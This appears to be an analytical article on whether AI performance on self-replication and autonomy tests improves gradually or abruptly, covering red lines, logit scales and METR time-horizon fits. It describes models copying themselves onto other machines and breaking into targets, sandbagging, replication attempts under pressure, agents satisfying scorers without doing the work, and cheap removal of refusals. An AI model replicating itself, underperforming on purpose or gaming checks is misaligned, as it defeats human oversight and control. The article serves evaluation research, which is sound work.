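# Do AI success rates on autonomy and self-replication tests rise gradually or in a jump? The measurements from 2023 to 2026

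## What a capability threshold is and what test scores can say about it

Governments, groups of scientists and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have named abilities, called *red lines*, that they think an AI model should not reach, or should not reach without specified safeguards. One example is self-replication, in which a model sets up working copies of itself on other computers and the copies can do the same. To find out how close a model is to a red line, evaluators give it tasks that resemble the ability and measure how often it succeeds. The result is a success rate, such as 6% or 60%, but a red line is either crossed or not. This difference matters most when a model falls just short of the line, because the next model could be slightly more dangerous or far more dangerous.

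In the *threshold model*, risk stays near zero until capability reaches a certain level, then becomes high. The argument for applying this to self-replication is that a chain of steps achieves nothing until it is complete. An AI model that gets onto a second machine but cannot start the copy there has not replicated. In the *graded model*, risk rises smoothly with capability. One argument for this view is that a weak AI model may try many times. If it succeeds in 5% of attempts, it has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts.

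If scores rise gradually, a developer can strengthen safeguards step by step. If they jump, low scores give no warning unless someone knows how far away the jump is, so the developer has to keep a safety buffer. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set one in the first version of its voluntary safety rules, in September 2023, which called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the next threshold. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, explaining in the changelog of the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of evaluations is not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. In an October 2024 entry in its online history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) judged the risk of having no buffer to be minimal because capability improvements at that time came "more smoothly with scale", but added that quantitative predictions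 might become necessary later. The entry gives no measurements to support the claim of smooth improvement.

### Self-replication as a red line

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes self-replication as a repeating process. An AI agent (a model that can run commands on a computer) has to obtain new computing power and install a copy of itself there, and the copies have to do the same without human oversight. A full copy consists of the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), its instructions, and its harness (the program through which it acts). The paper also explains that self-replication worries people who study loss of control because stopping a spreading agent requires disabling every copy.

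The best-known statement of the red line comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) declares that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" unless humans explicitly approve and assist. The ban covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The other four red lines concern power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses, and deception of designers or regulators. According to the newsletter issue *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed the statement at the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

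The signatories attached no numbers to these red lines. They did not say whether a model that copies itself in one attempt out of seventeen is "able" to do so. They recognized this gap and called for methods to make the red lines testable before there is a meaningful risk of a model crossing them. They also said developers should have to show, by rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the red lines.

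Anthropic had its own version before the Beijing meeting. Its 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and a model that showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", as quoted in the online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, reached level 3 (ASL-3), which brought stricter security. In October 2024 the company turned this trigger into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would prompt further tests and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer require the safeguards themselves. Anthropic explained that the capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require the ASL-3 standard. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In the version in force since 8 July 2026, the table of thresholds has no row for self-replication. Its four rows cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in sensitive positions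 that could carry out sabotage, and the automation of research and development.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a similar change. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would track and guard against catastrophic risks. The second version, *Preparedness Framework*, separates Tracked Categories from Research Categories, which are areas that could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that announced the change, lists autonomous replication and adaptation among the five Research Categories. Air and colleagues observe that replication therefore no longer holds up a release.

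The two companies revised their judgement of how much harm a given level of the ability would do, and how soon. Neither justified its decision by pointing to weak test results. Scores on RepliBench, a set of tests of single steps in replication, rose between 2023 and 2025, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body. Many scientists remain concerned. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that signatories of this later IDAIS text warned of a potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

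Two cases from 2026 show how hard it is to apply a yes-or-no threshold when the evidence comes in degrees. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack ability, which calls for its strongest safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model had reached that level, a change the company attributed to evidence from the intervening 25 days. In February, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged in the same notice that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. The rules are also changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new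 Preparedness Framework was on the way, though OpenAI still applied the existing one to Astra two weeks later.

### Odds, logits and the width of a transition

To judge whether a series of scores climbs a stair or a ramp, one needs a suitable scale, and percentages are a poor one near 0% and 100%. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the number of successes, while a rise from 50% to 51% hardly matters, yet both are one percentage point. Statisticians often use odds instead. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), the number of successes for each failure. The *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds:

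logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

| Success rate | Odds (successes to failures) | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Suppose five successive models score the five rates in the table. On a percentage scale, the success rate rises slowly, then jumps by 40 points twice, then levels off. In logits, the steps are nearly equal, at 2.4, 2.2, 2.2 and 2.4. The jump in the middle matters to anyone dealing with a model that now succeeds nine times in ten, but it is not evidence that the models' underlying ability grew faster at that point.

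A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit, which is a problem because tests of dangerous abilities often produce scores of 0%. AISI usually repeats each task ten times per model. A model with a true success rate of 10% will fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 1% will do so 90% of the time. Ten failures cannot reliably distinguish these two models, even though they are 2.4 logits apart, more than half the distance between success rates of 10% and 90%.

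The *logistic function* turns a logit x back into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When x changes at a constant rate, p follows an S-shaped curve, so a logistic curve is a straight line on the logit scale. The steepness of that line is the *slope*, β. Where the horizontal axis is the length of a task, β is the number of logits by which success falls each time the task doubles in length. From β follows the *transition width*, the distance over which success goes from 10% to 90% or back. The two rates lie 2 × 2.20 = 4.39 logits apart (the last digit reflects rounding), and therefore

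transition width = 4.39/β

Calculations with two invented slopes illustrate the formula. With β = 1, the fall from 90% to 10% success takes 4.4 doublings of task length, so a model that succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 10% of tasks that take about 21 hours. With β = 4, the same fall takes 1.1 doublings, and the model would reach 10% at a little over two hours. The slope matters for thresholds that developers state in hours. Anthropic's 2024 autonomy evaluation referred to tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. With β = 1, a model that succeeds half the time at four hours would succeed 73% of the time at two hours and 27% at eight, and it is hard to say whether such a model "can do" these tasks. With β = 4, the figures are 98% and 2%, so four hours comes close to separating the tasks the model can do from those it can't.

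A logistic curve looks like a stair when its transition is narrow compared with the distance between one model and the next. If a model scores 10% on a task and its successor gains one logit, the successor scores 23%. If the successor gains 4.4 logits instead, it scores 90%, and evaluators never test a model in between. To the extent that risk follows success on the task, it rises gradually in the first case and jumps in the second, although the starting score is the same. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from a single score just below a threshold how dangerous the next model will be.

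### Three curves with three slopes

People who speak of a "steep" or "smooth" curve may have any of three different curves in mind.

One kind of curve plots a single model's success rate against task length, measured as the time a skilled person would need. Success falls as the tasks get longer. The research organisation METR uses such a curve to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The slope shows how quickly one model's reliability falls with task length, not how capabilities change over time.

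Another kind of curve plots success on the same task, or the same group of tasks, across successive models. AISI reports that in late 2023 the best models completed software tasks that take a person at least an hour in fewer than 5% of attempts, and by mid-2025 in more than 40%. In logits that is a rise of at least 2.5, a bit more than half of a full transition, in roughly a year and a half (arithmetic). To predict such a curve from the slope over task length, one also has to know how fast the time horizon grows, and to assume that newer models' curves have the same slope and that the task is typical for its length. For the same slope over length, with β equal to 1, the transition on a fixed task takes 26 months if the horizon doubles every six months and 13 months if it doubles every three (arithmetic with invented rates).

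The curve that matters for safety plots harm against success. Benchmarks can't measure it, and it need not have the same shape as the others. A population of model copies grows if each working copy produces on average more than one further copy before someone stops it, and dies out if the average is below one. A modest rise in the success rate can move a model across that line, so harm may jump even when success rises gradually. A sudden improvement in test scores could also add little danger at first, because AISI cautions that its replication tasks are simplified versions of real actions and that a real attempt would need several actions in sequence without detection. Anyone who uses the slope of a test curve to support the threshold model of risk, or the graded one, therefore also needs to show how harm changes with success.

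### What a model can do and what it would do

All of this concerns *capability*, which is whether a model succeeds if it tries, rather than *propensity*, which is whether it would try. Air and colleagues draw this distinction for self-replication, and the Beijing statement also reflects it. Its signatories wrote that no system should be "able" to copy itself, but that no system should "take actions" to gain undue power. The replication line therefore forbids the ability even if the system never uses it.

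There is less evidence on propensity, and the results depend on the set-up. In its report, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the language models tried to replicate when they controlled a computing cluster and came under operational pressure. The two findings are compatible if "spontaneous" excludes situations built to provoke the behaviour. Capability also comes first in safety arguments. Anthropic expects a developer's early case against sabotage to rest heavily on what its models cannot do, with evidence about their propensities added as the risk becomes harder to rule out. And if a person deliberately releases a self-replicating agent, the agent doesn't have to be inclined to replicate unprompted.

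The success rates discussed here come from tests of capability, and in nearly all of them the evaluators tell the model to attempt the task. Propensity can still distort the scores. A model might underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to, but had not caught one doing it unprompted during its tests. Refusals are a more common problem. When Air and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to break into a test machine and install a copy of another model there, it refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12. That works out to 33% of the runs in which it tried and 15% of all runs, a gap of about one logit caused by refusals rather than lack of skill. Refusals offer some protection when people can reach a model only through its developer's servers. They offer very little when anyone can download the model's weights, because, as AISI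 notes, cheap and basic techniques remove them, so the higher figure is the better guide for those models.

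## Choosing the task, the score and the scale

Between December 2024 and May 2026, three teams tested language models on self-replication and reported success rates of 90%, 65% and 0%. The model that scored 0% was far stronger than the one that scored 90%. Much of the difference comes from choices evaluators make before fitting a curve, and these choices can also make steady progress look sudden, or the reverse.

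### What counts as replicating

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, Fudan University, December 2024) reports tests of two models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers told each model to replicate itself "on the local device" and then left it alone. A trial counted as a success if, at the end, a second copy was running separately from the original, with its own model server and agent program. Neither model refused, and the Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five.

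In their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 systems. The copy now had to run in a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves like a second computer. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best succeeded in 70%. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives one 14-billion-parameter model's success rate as 10% in the introduction and 30% in the results, and it puts the number of successful systems at nine, not 11, in the discussion.

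In both tests the system already had access to the machine it had to copy itself to. In 2025 it had to authenticate first, but the instructions included the passkey. Pan and colleagues defend this by treating acquiring computers and copying as separate abilities. They add that users already give agents access to other devices, and that an agent might find a passkey in a file. This is a fair reason to test copying alone, but a weaker one for declaring the red line passed, because the Beijing statement concerns copying without human approval and assistance, and here people ordered the copying and supplied the access.

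Air and colleagues also required the model to break into the target machine. On that definition, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 2 of 36 runs and GPT-5 (August 2025) in none of 47. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs and GPT-5 in 45, but GPT-5 moved the weights across in only 20 and never got a model server running. The later stages were also harder than in the Fudan tests. The weights, which belonged to a Qwen model because OpenAI's are not available to copy, came to about 119 gigabytes, and the agent had to install the serving software itself. The Fudan systems also had to install missing software, but their project folder held a ready-made script for starting the server. The overall success rate is the product of the rates at each stage, so a rate of zero at any stage makes the overall rate zero.

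Some definitions of self-replication are also easier to meet. *SOCK*, a small preprint by Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), gave eight models five tasks, the simplest of which was to copy a file within one folder. The models passed 26 of 40, or 65%. A trend line through these three results would show success at self-replication falling as models improved.

### Partial credit and complete success

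After choosing a task, evaluators have to decide whether a model that completes most of it gets any credit. Suppose replication takes eight steps, and five successive models complete each step in 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of attempts, respectively, independently of the other steps. Each model's chance of completing all eight is then its success rate per step raised to the eighth power.

| Success on each step | Success on all eight | Logit of success on all eight | At least one full success in ten attempts |
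|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | −5.54 | 4% |
| 60% | 1.7% | −4.07 | 16% |
| 70% | 5.8% | −2.79 | 45% |
| 80% | 16.8% | −1.60 | 84% |
| 90% | 43.0% | −0.28 | 99.6% |

(Arithmetic with invented rates.)

An evaluator who scores single steps sees success rates rise by ten points from each model to the next. One who scores only complete chains sees almost no success from the first three of the same models, then a rise of 11 points, then one of 26.

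The best-known version of this argument dates from 2023 and concerns "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined these as abilities that small models lack and large models have, which makes them hard to predict from small models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps could come from the scoring. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If a correct answer needs L correct tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with a probability of about p^L. Accuracy on long answers can therefore stay near zero and then rise sharply while p improves smoothly. The formula assumes that errors are independent. The three researchers acknowledge that this is not true, but the formula reproduced the shape of the published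 curves.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks. When only a fully correct answer counted, the ability seemed to appear abruptly on answers of four or five digits. When the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens, the models improved smoothly with size. The paper also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language tasks, appeared under two scores, both all-or-nothing.

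Some jumps survive a change of score, however. The 2022 paper had already rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jump remained in all three. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marks on two multiple-choice exams with the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still turned upwards once the model's training loss, a measure of its prediction error, fell below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add from many random starting points and measured their errors on a continuous scale, and the results still fell into clusters. By contrast, *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found evidence that the choice of score can produce a jump. Nineteen models scored near zero on multi-step problems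 up to a certain amount of training computation, after which scores rose suddenly. A regression predicted the larger models' scores at every intermediate step and failed only at the last one, which the paper attributes to errors that accumulate along the chain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and these experiments support that. None of them tested agents on long tasks, so they don't settle whether a jump in replication success would come from the choice of score.

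Another reply to the metric argument accepts the mathematics but holds, as the threshold model does, that an unfinished chain achieves nothing. In 20 runs, GPT-5 moved the weights but started no server. Those runs would have earned substantial partial credit, yet they produced no copy. If only a working copy does harm, the all-or-nothing score is the right one for judging how dangerous a model is now, and a jump in that score is a real jump in danger even if every underlying skill improved smoothly. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, stresses that emergent abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. For replication, that problem is only partly solved, because someone has to find a partial score that rises early and reliably predicts complete success.

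The four milestones in the 2025 Fudan test could serve as a score: getting access, moving the files, starting the model and starting the agent. Llama 3.3 70B completed 32% more of them on average than Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size released five months earlier. Composite scores are riskier, because a sudden rise could happen just because a model had become faster. Raizada and colleagues combined success with speed, stealth and use of resources in one number. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and scored 7.58, while GPT-5 passed two and scored 32.52.

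### How many attempts

Evaluators often let a model try a task several times and count one success as a pass. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

RepliBench uses pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in 7% of single attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 0.93^10, or 48%, so its pass@10 is 52%. By the same calculation, a model with a pass@10 of 50% succeeds in only about 6.7% of single attempts.

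Repeated attempts also make the curve steeper. On single attempts, a model has to gain 4.4 logits to go from 10% to 90%. Pass@10 makes the same move when single-attempt success rises from 1.0% to 20.6%, a gain of only 3.2 logits (arithmetic). The last column of the table shows pass@10 rising from 16% to 84% after two ten-point gains in success on each step, while success on the full chain in one attempt reaches only 17%.

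The formula fails when attempts are not independent. Suppose a model always succeeds on 7 of 100 versions of a task and never on the other 93. Its average success rate is 7%, and ten attempts at each version still give a pass@10 of 7%. Evaluators can check for this by reporting results for each version. Choosing a k above 1 also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. That may hold for someone who runs an agent against many weakly defended machines, but not for an agent whose first failure alerts its operators.

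### Percentages, logits and zeros

Plotting success on a logit scale removes most of the apparent jump in the table. The chance of completing all eight steps rises by 1.5, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.3 logits from one model to the next, which is close to a straight line. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives a hypothetical example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. These scores rise by 0.7, 0.8 and then 3.6 logits (calculated here), so the last rise stands out on either scale. The survey uses the example to criticize a statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the full range of scores by the typical step between models. The statistic is 8.5 in this example, far below the cut-off of 100, so it misses the jump. Whether progress was sudden is therefore better judged from the steps in logits and how far apart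 the models are.

A score of zero, which has no logit, still leaves a range of possible success rates. GPT-5's 0 of 47 is compatible with any success rate low enough that 47 failures in a row would not be surprising. The usual limit is the rate at which such a run of failures would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^47 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/47) = 6.2%

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the limit, here 6.4%. A model with a true rate of 6.2% would have a 47% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (arithmetic). Opus 4's 2 of 36, or 5.6%, is below the limit, so the two results don't show that Opus 4 was better at replication.

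To get a logit for a score of zero, analysts sometimes add half a success and half a failure to the count. This gives −4.55 for GPT-5's 0 of 47 and −5.14 for the 0 of 85 that Air and colleagues recorded for its successor, GPT-5.1. A chart of these values would make GPT-5.1 look weaker than GPT-5 only because evaluators had tested it more often. It is better to plot the upper limit on the success rate and mark it as a limit.

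The same problem affects the 2025 claim by Pan and colleagues that self-replication "emerges" when a system's average score on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, exceeds 39. They based this on the failure of every system below that score, but a system with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten trials about 5% of the time. Success rates also rose with LiveBench scores across the 32 systems, with a correlation of 0.69. Either a threshold at 39 or a gradual rise measured in steps of ten percentage points would produce this pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in arithmetic tests, where models that seemed to score zero did better than chance once they were tested on enough questions.

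Charts of progress often show only the best score so far. The line stays flat until a model sets a record, then rises vertically, so it looks like a staircase whatever the underlying trend. It also keeps lucky scores and discards unlucky ones. If evaluators tested five equally able models ten times each, and each had a true success rate of 20%, there would be a 47% chance that at least one scored 40% or more. The record line would then reach at least double the true rate, although nothing had improved. Testing fewer models makes each step larger. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that very large jumps in performance appear to be rare, particularly when the tested models are close together in training computation. The company's researchers do take seriously one argument for future jumps, that a certain level of coherent reasoning might unlock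 several abilities at once. A chart showing every model, with error bars, would let readers see such a jump if it came.

As with GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-122B has two success rates, 19% of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse and 7% of all 124. Over ten independent attempts, the calculated chance of at least one success is 88% at the first rate and 53% at the second. Refusals can also distort the trend, because their rates differ between models. In the tests by Air and colleagues, GPT-5 refused in 6% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 33% and GPT-5.4 in 56%. Counting refusals as failures would therefore hide part of the gain in skill from one release to the next. Leaving them out can also mislead, because the remaining runs may not be typical. The team used seven wordings of the prompt, and if a model refuses some wordings more often than others, its success rate mainly reflects the prompts it accepted. Evaluators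 can avoid this ambiguity by publishing attempts, refusals and successes for each wording.

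## Fitting a curve of success against task length

A success rate on one task, or on ten tasks of similar difficulty, gives only one point on a curve. To measure a slope, evaluators need tasks that range from trivial to very hard, and a scale of difficulty that does not depend on the models they are testing. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), and most published slopes come from METR or from re-analyses of its data.

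### How METR collects the data

The second version of METR's task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Most concern software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all are scored automatically. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours. When METR (2026) replaced the first version in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and the new values mostly fell within the earlier margins of error.

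METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to make timed attempts at the tasks, usually about four per task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, because two is one doubling away from both. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate. It also ignores people's failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them would raise models' horizons by 28–47%.

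The models attempt the same tasks with the same instructions. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of estimates, describes six independent runs per task, though earlier models typically had eight. Every run counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark from human performance. For the five longest-running research tasks, which it rates at eight hours each, the mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check whether the agent in a suspicious run satisfied the scorer without doing the work.

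For each model, every task has a human completion time and a success rate. Tasks of the same length can have very different success rates. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A curve fitted to such data predicts the average success rate for tasks of a given length, so it can be far off for an individual task.

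### The formula and its two unknowns

METR models the probability p that an agent completes a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, β is the slope, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is σ(0), or 50%. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of task length lowers the logit by β. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, an eight-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so its logit is −1.2 and the predicted success rate is 23%. A 30-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, and its predicted success rate is 77%.

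The tasks supply t and the observed success rates, and a computer searches for the h and β that fit them best. For each task it takes the observed success rate S and the rate p that the curve predicts, and calculates

S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)

A curve's score on a task is the average log-likelihood of the agent's attempts. If an agent passed six of eight attempts, the score is −0.56 when the curve predicts 75% success, −0.69 when it predicts 50% and −1.16 when it predicts 99%. METR fits each model separately, choosing the curve with the highest weighted total over all tasks. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR estimates the margins of error by repeating the fit many times on random resamplings of the families, tasks and attempts.

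Kwa, West and colleagues judged the original fit to be fairly good, except for a visible jump in success rates between tasks shorter than a minute and those longer than a minute. The shorter and longer tasks came from different collections, so the jump may reflect a difference between the collections as much as an effect of length.

### One slope in two units

The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, and the value of β depends on it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 on the organisation's own suite. It also gives an example in which a β of 0.25 means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28. Since e^0.25 is 1.28, β in that post is measured in logits per doubling. At the average β of 0.6, each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 (e^0.6).

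In a research note of March 2026, METR gives a formula for the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

This holds only if the logarithms are natural. An 80% success rate has odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of ln 4. Setting β(ln h − ln t) equal to ln 4 and solving for t gives the formula. The β in it therefore counts the logits lost each time the task becomes e = 2.718 times longer, which is more than a doubling. Since a doubling is only 0.693 of that distance on a logarithmic scale,

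β per doubling = 0.693 × β in natural logarithms

so METR's average of 0.6 per doubling corresponds to 0.87 in the March formula. Someone who puts 0.6 straight into that formula gets a 50% horizon ten times the 80% horizon, when the correct ratio is five (arithmetic). Other researchers also differ in their units. Nguyen and Fithian write their models with base-2 logarithms, while Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses natural ones.

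### What the published horizons imply

The conversion makes it possible to recover β from any published pair of horizons. On the straight line in logits, success falls from 80% to 50% over ln 4 = 1.386 logits. At β logits per doubling, that takes 1.386/β doublings, so

50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon = 2^(1.386/β)

The ratio is 5.0 at β = 0.6 and 11 at β = 0.4. Solving the formula for β gives β = 1.386 ÷ log₂(ratio).

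Three models provide a check. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the LessWrong forum, collects METR's figures for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's March note gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. It also gives an adjusted 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, which METR says is 9% above the unadjusted one, so the unadjusted 80% horizon must be about 1 hour 10 minutes.

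| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | β per doubling | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.63 | 7.0 doublings |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.56 | 7.8 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 0.41 | 10.7 doublings |

(The last three columns are arithmetic.)

The slopes for the two OpenAI models match the average of 0.6, which confirms that METR's July 2025 post gives β per doubling of task length. The slope for Opus 4.6 is clearly shallower. Its β of 0.59 looks like the average only because it is expressed in natural logarithms rather than per doubling.

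The last column gives the transition width, 4.39/β, which is the number of doublings in task length over which success falls from 90% to 10%, where β is the slope. At a slope of 0.6 the width is 7.3 doublings, so the tasks become about 160 times longer. At 0.4 it is 11 doublings, or a factor of about 2,000. By my calculation, the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 predicts 90% success on tasks of about 18 minutes and 10% on tasks of about 480 hours, or twelve working weeks. Success falls too gradually for any task length to come close to separating the tasks the model can do from those it can't.

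These slopes come from METR's tasks. METR also fitted the same kind of curve to public scores on several benchmarks in other fields, and the slopes differed. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, β was much higher than 0.6. On Video-MME, a test of video understanding, length hardly mattered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths are one minute and 45 minutes, this works out to a fall of about 0.14 logits per doubling. METR decided that a time horizon means little when more than half of the models have a β below 0.25, and left such benchmarks out of its main analysis.

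Work outside benchmarks offers a rough check. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimated that by October 2026 its agents were completing 46% of its two-to-four-hour research assignments without human help, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour ones. The bands are one doubling apart, so this works out to a fall of 0.46 logits per doubling. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, which works out to a fall of 0.69 logits. Two bands give only a rough estimate of the slope, and OpenAI was assessing its own agents. Still, the two values are on either side of 0.6, and the fall was no steeper in October than in March.

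### One slope for all models

The table suggests that newer models might have shallower curves. METR's March note tested whether the differences in slope between models are large enough to be worth estimating. It compared about a dozen ways of fitting the curve by *cross-validation*, which means hiding part of the data, fitting the curve to the rest and measuring how well it predicts the hidden part. For each model, METR hid one whole family of tasks at a time, because tasks in a family resemble each other and results on some would help predict results on the others.

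The version that predicted best on both measures of error gave each model its own horizon but used the same slope for all of them. METR had first tried moving each model's slope part of the way towards the average, and the further it moved them, the better the predictions became. Moving them all the way gives a common slope. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 models, hiding a fifth of the task families at a time. The common slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures of prediction.

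For Opus 4.6, METR's figures for the common-slope version work out to a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours. Their ratio of 5.2 implies a common slope of about 0.58 per doubling, close to the average METR had given eight months earlier. Using the common slope lowered the model's 50% horizon by more than three hours and raised its 80% horizon by more than a third. Most of the apparent flattening in the table may therefore come from the difficulty of estimating a slope for a single model whose horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

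With a common slope, the curves of all models are parallel lines on the logit scale, and a better model's line lies further to the right. A model with twice the horizon of its predecessor gains 0.58 logits on every task. A task on which the old model succeeded 10% of the time rises to 17%, one at 50% rises to 64%, and one at 80% rises to 88% (arithmetic). If the curves had steepened over time, later models would be more sharply divided between tasks they can do and tasks they can't, but METR's data show no clear sign of this. In its 2025 comparison, METR found similar slopes for weak and strong models on its own suite, on LiveCodeBench and on a mathematics contest. The slope changed with ability only on Video-MME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. There it became shallower as the best models approached the maximum score.

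The shared slope's win in cross-validation shows only that, with 228 tasks, estimating a separate slope for each model adds more error than ignoring any real differences between them. A modest trend in steepness could still go undetected in data of this size.

### Half-lives and other shapes

Parallel lines describe how the models compare with each other, but the lines need not be straight. The main alternative comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who applied the mathematics of survival to AI agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent faces a constant risk of fatal error for every minute of human work in the task. Its chance of getting through then shrinks by the same factor with each added minute, like the surviving fraction of a radioactive substance:

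p = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, a task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has 12.5%. The model is the continuous version of a chain of steps that must all succeed, although Ord showed that the steps need not be equally long or equally hard. It has one unknown per agent, while the logistic curve has two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the same two models on a collection of mathematical programming problems and describes the logistic curve as more flexible but requiring the second unknown.

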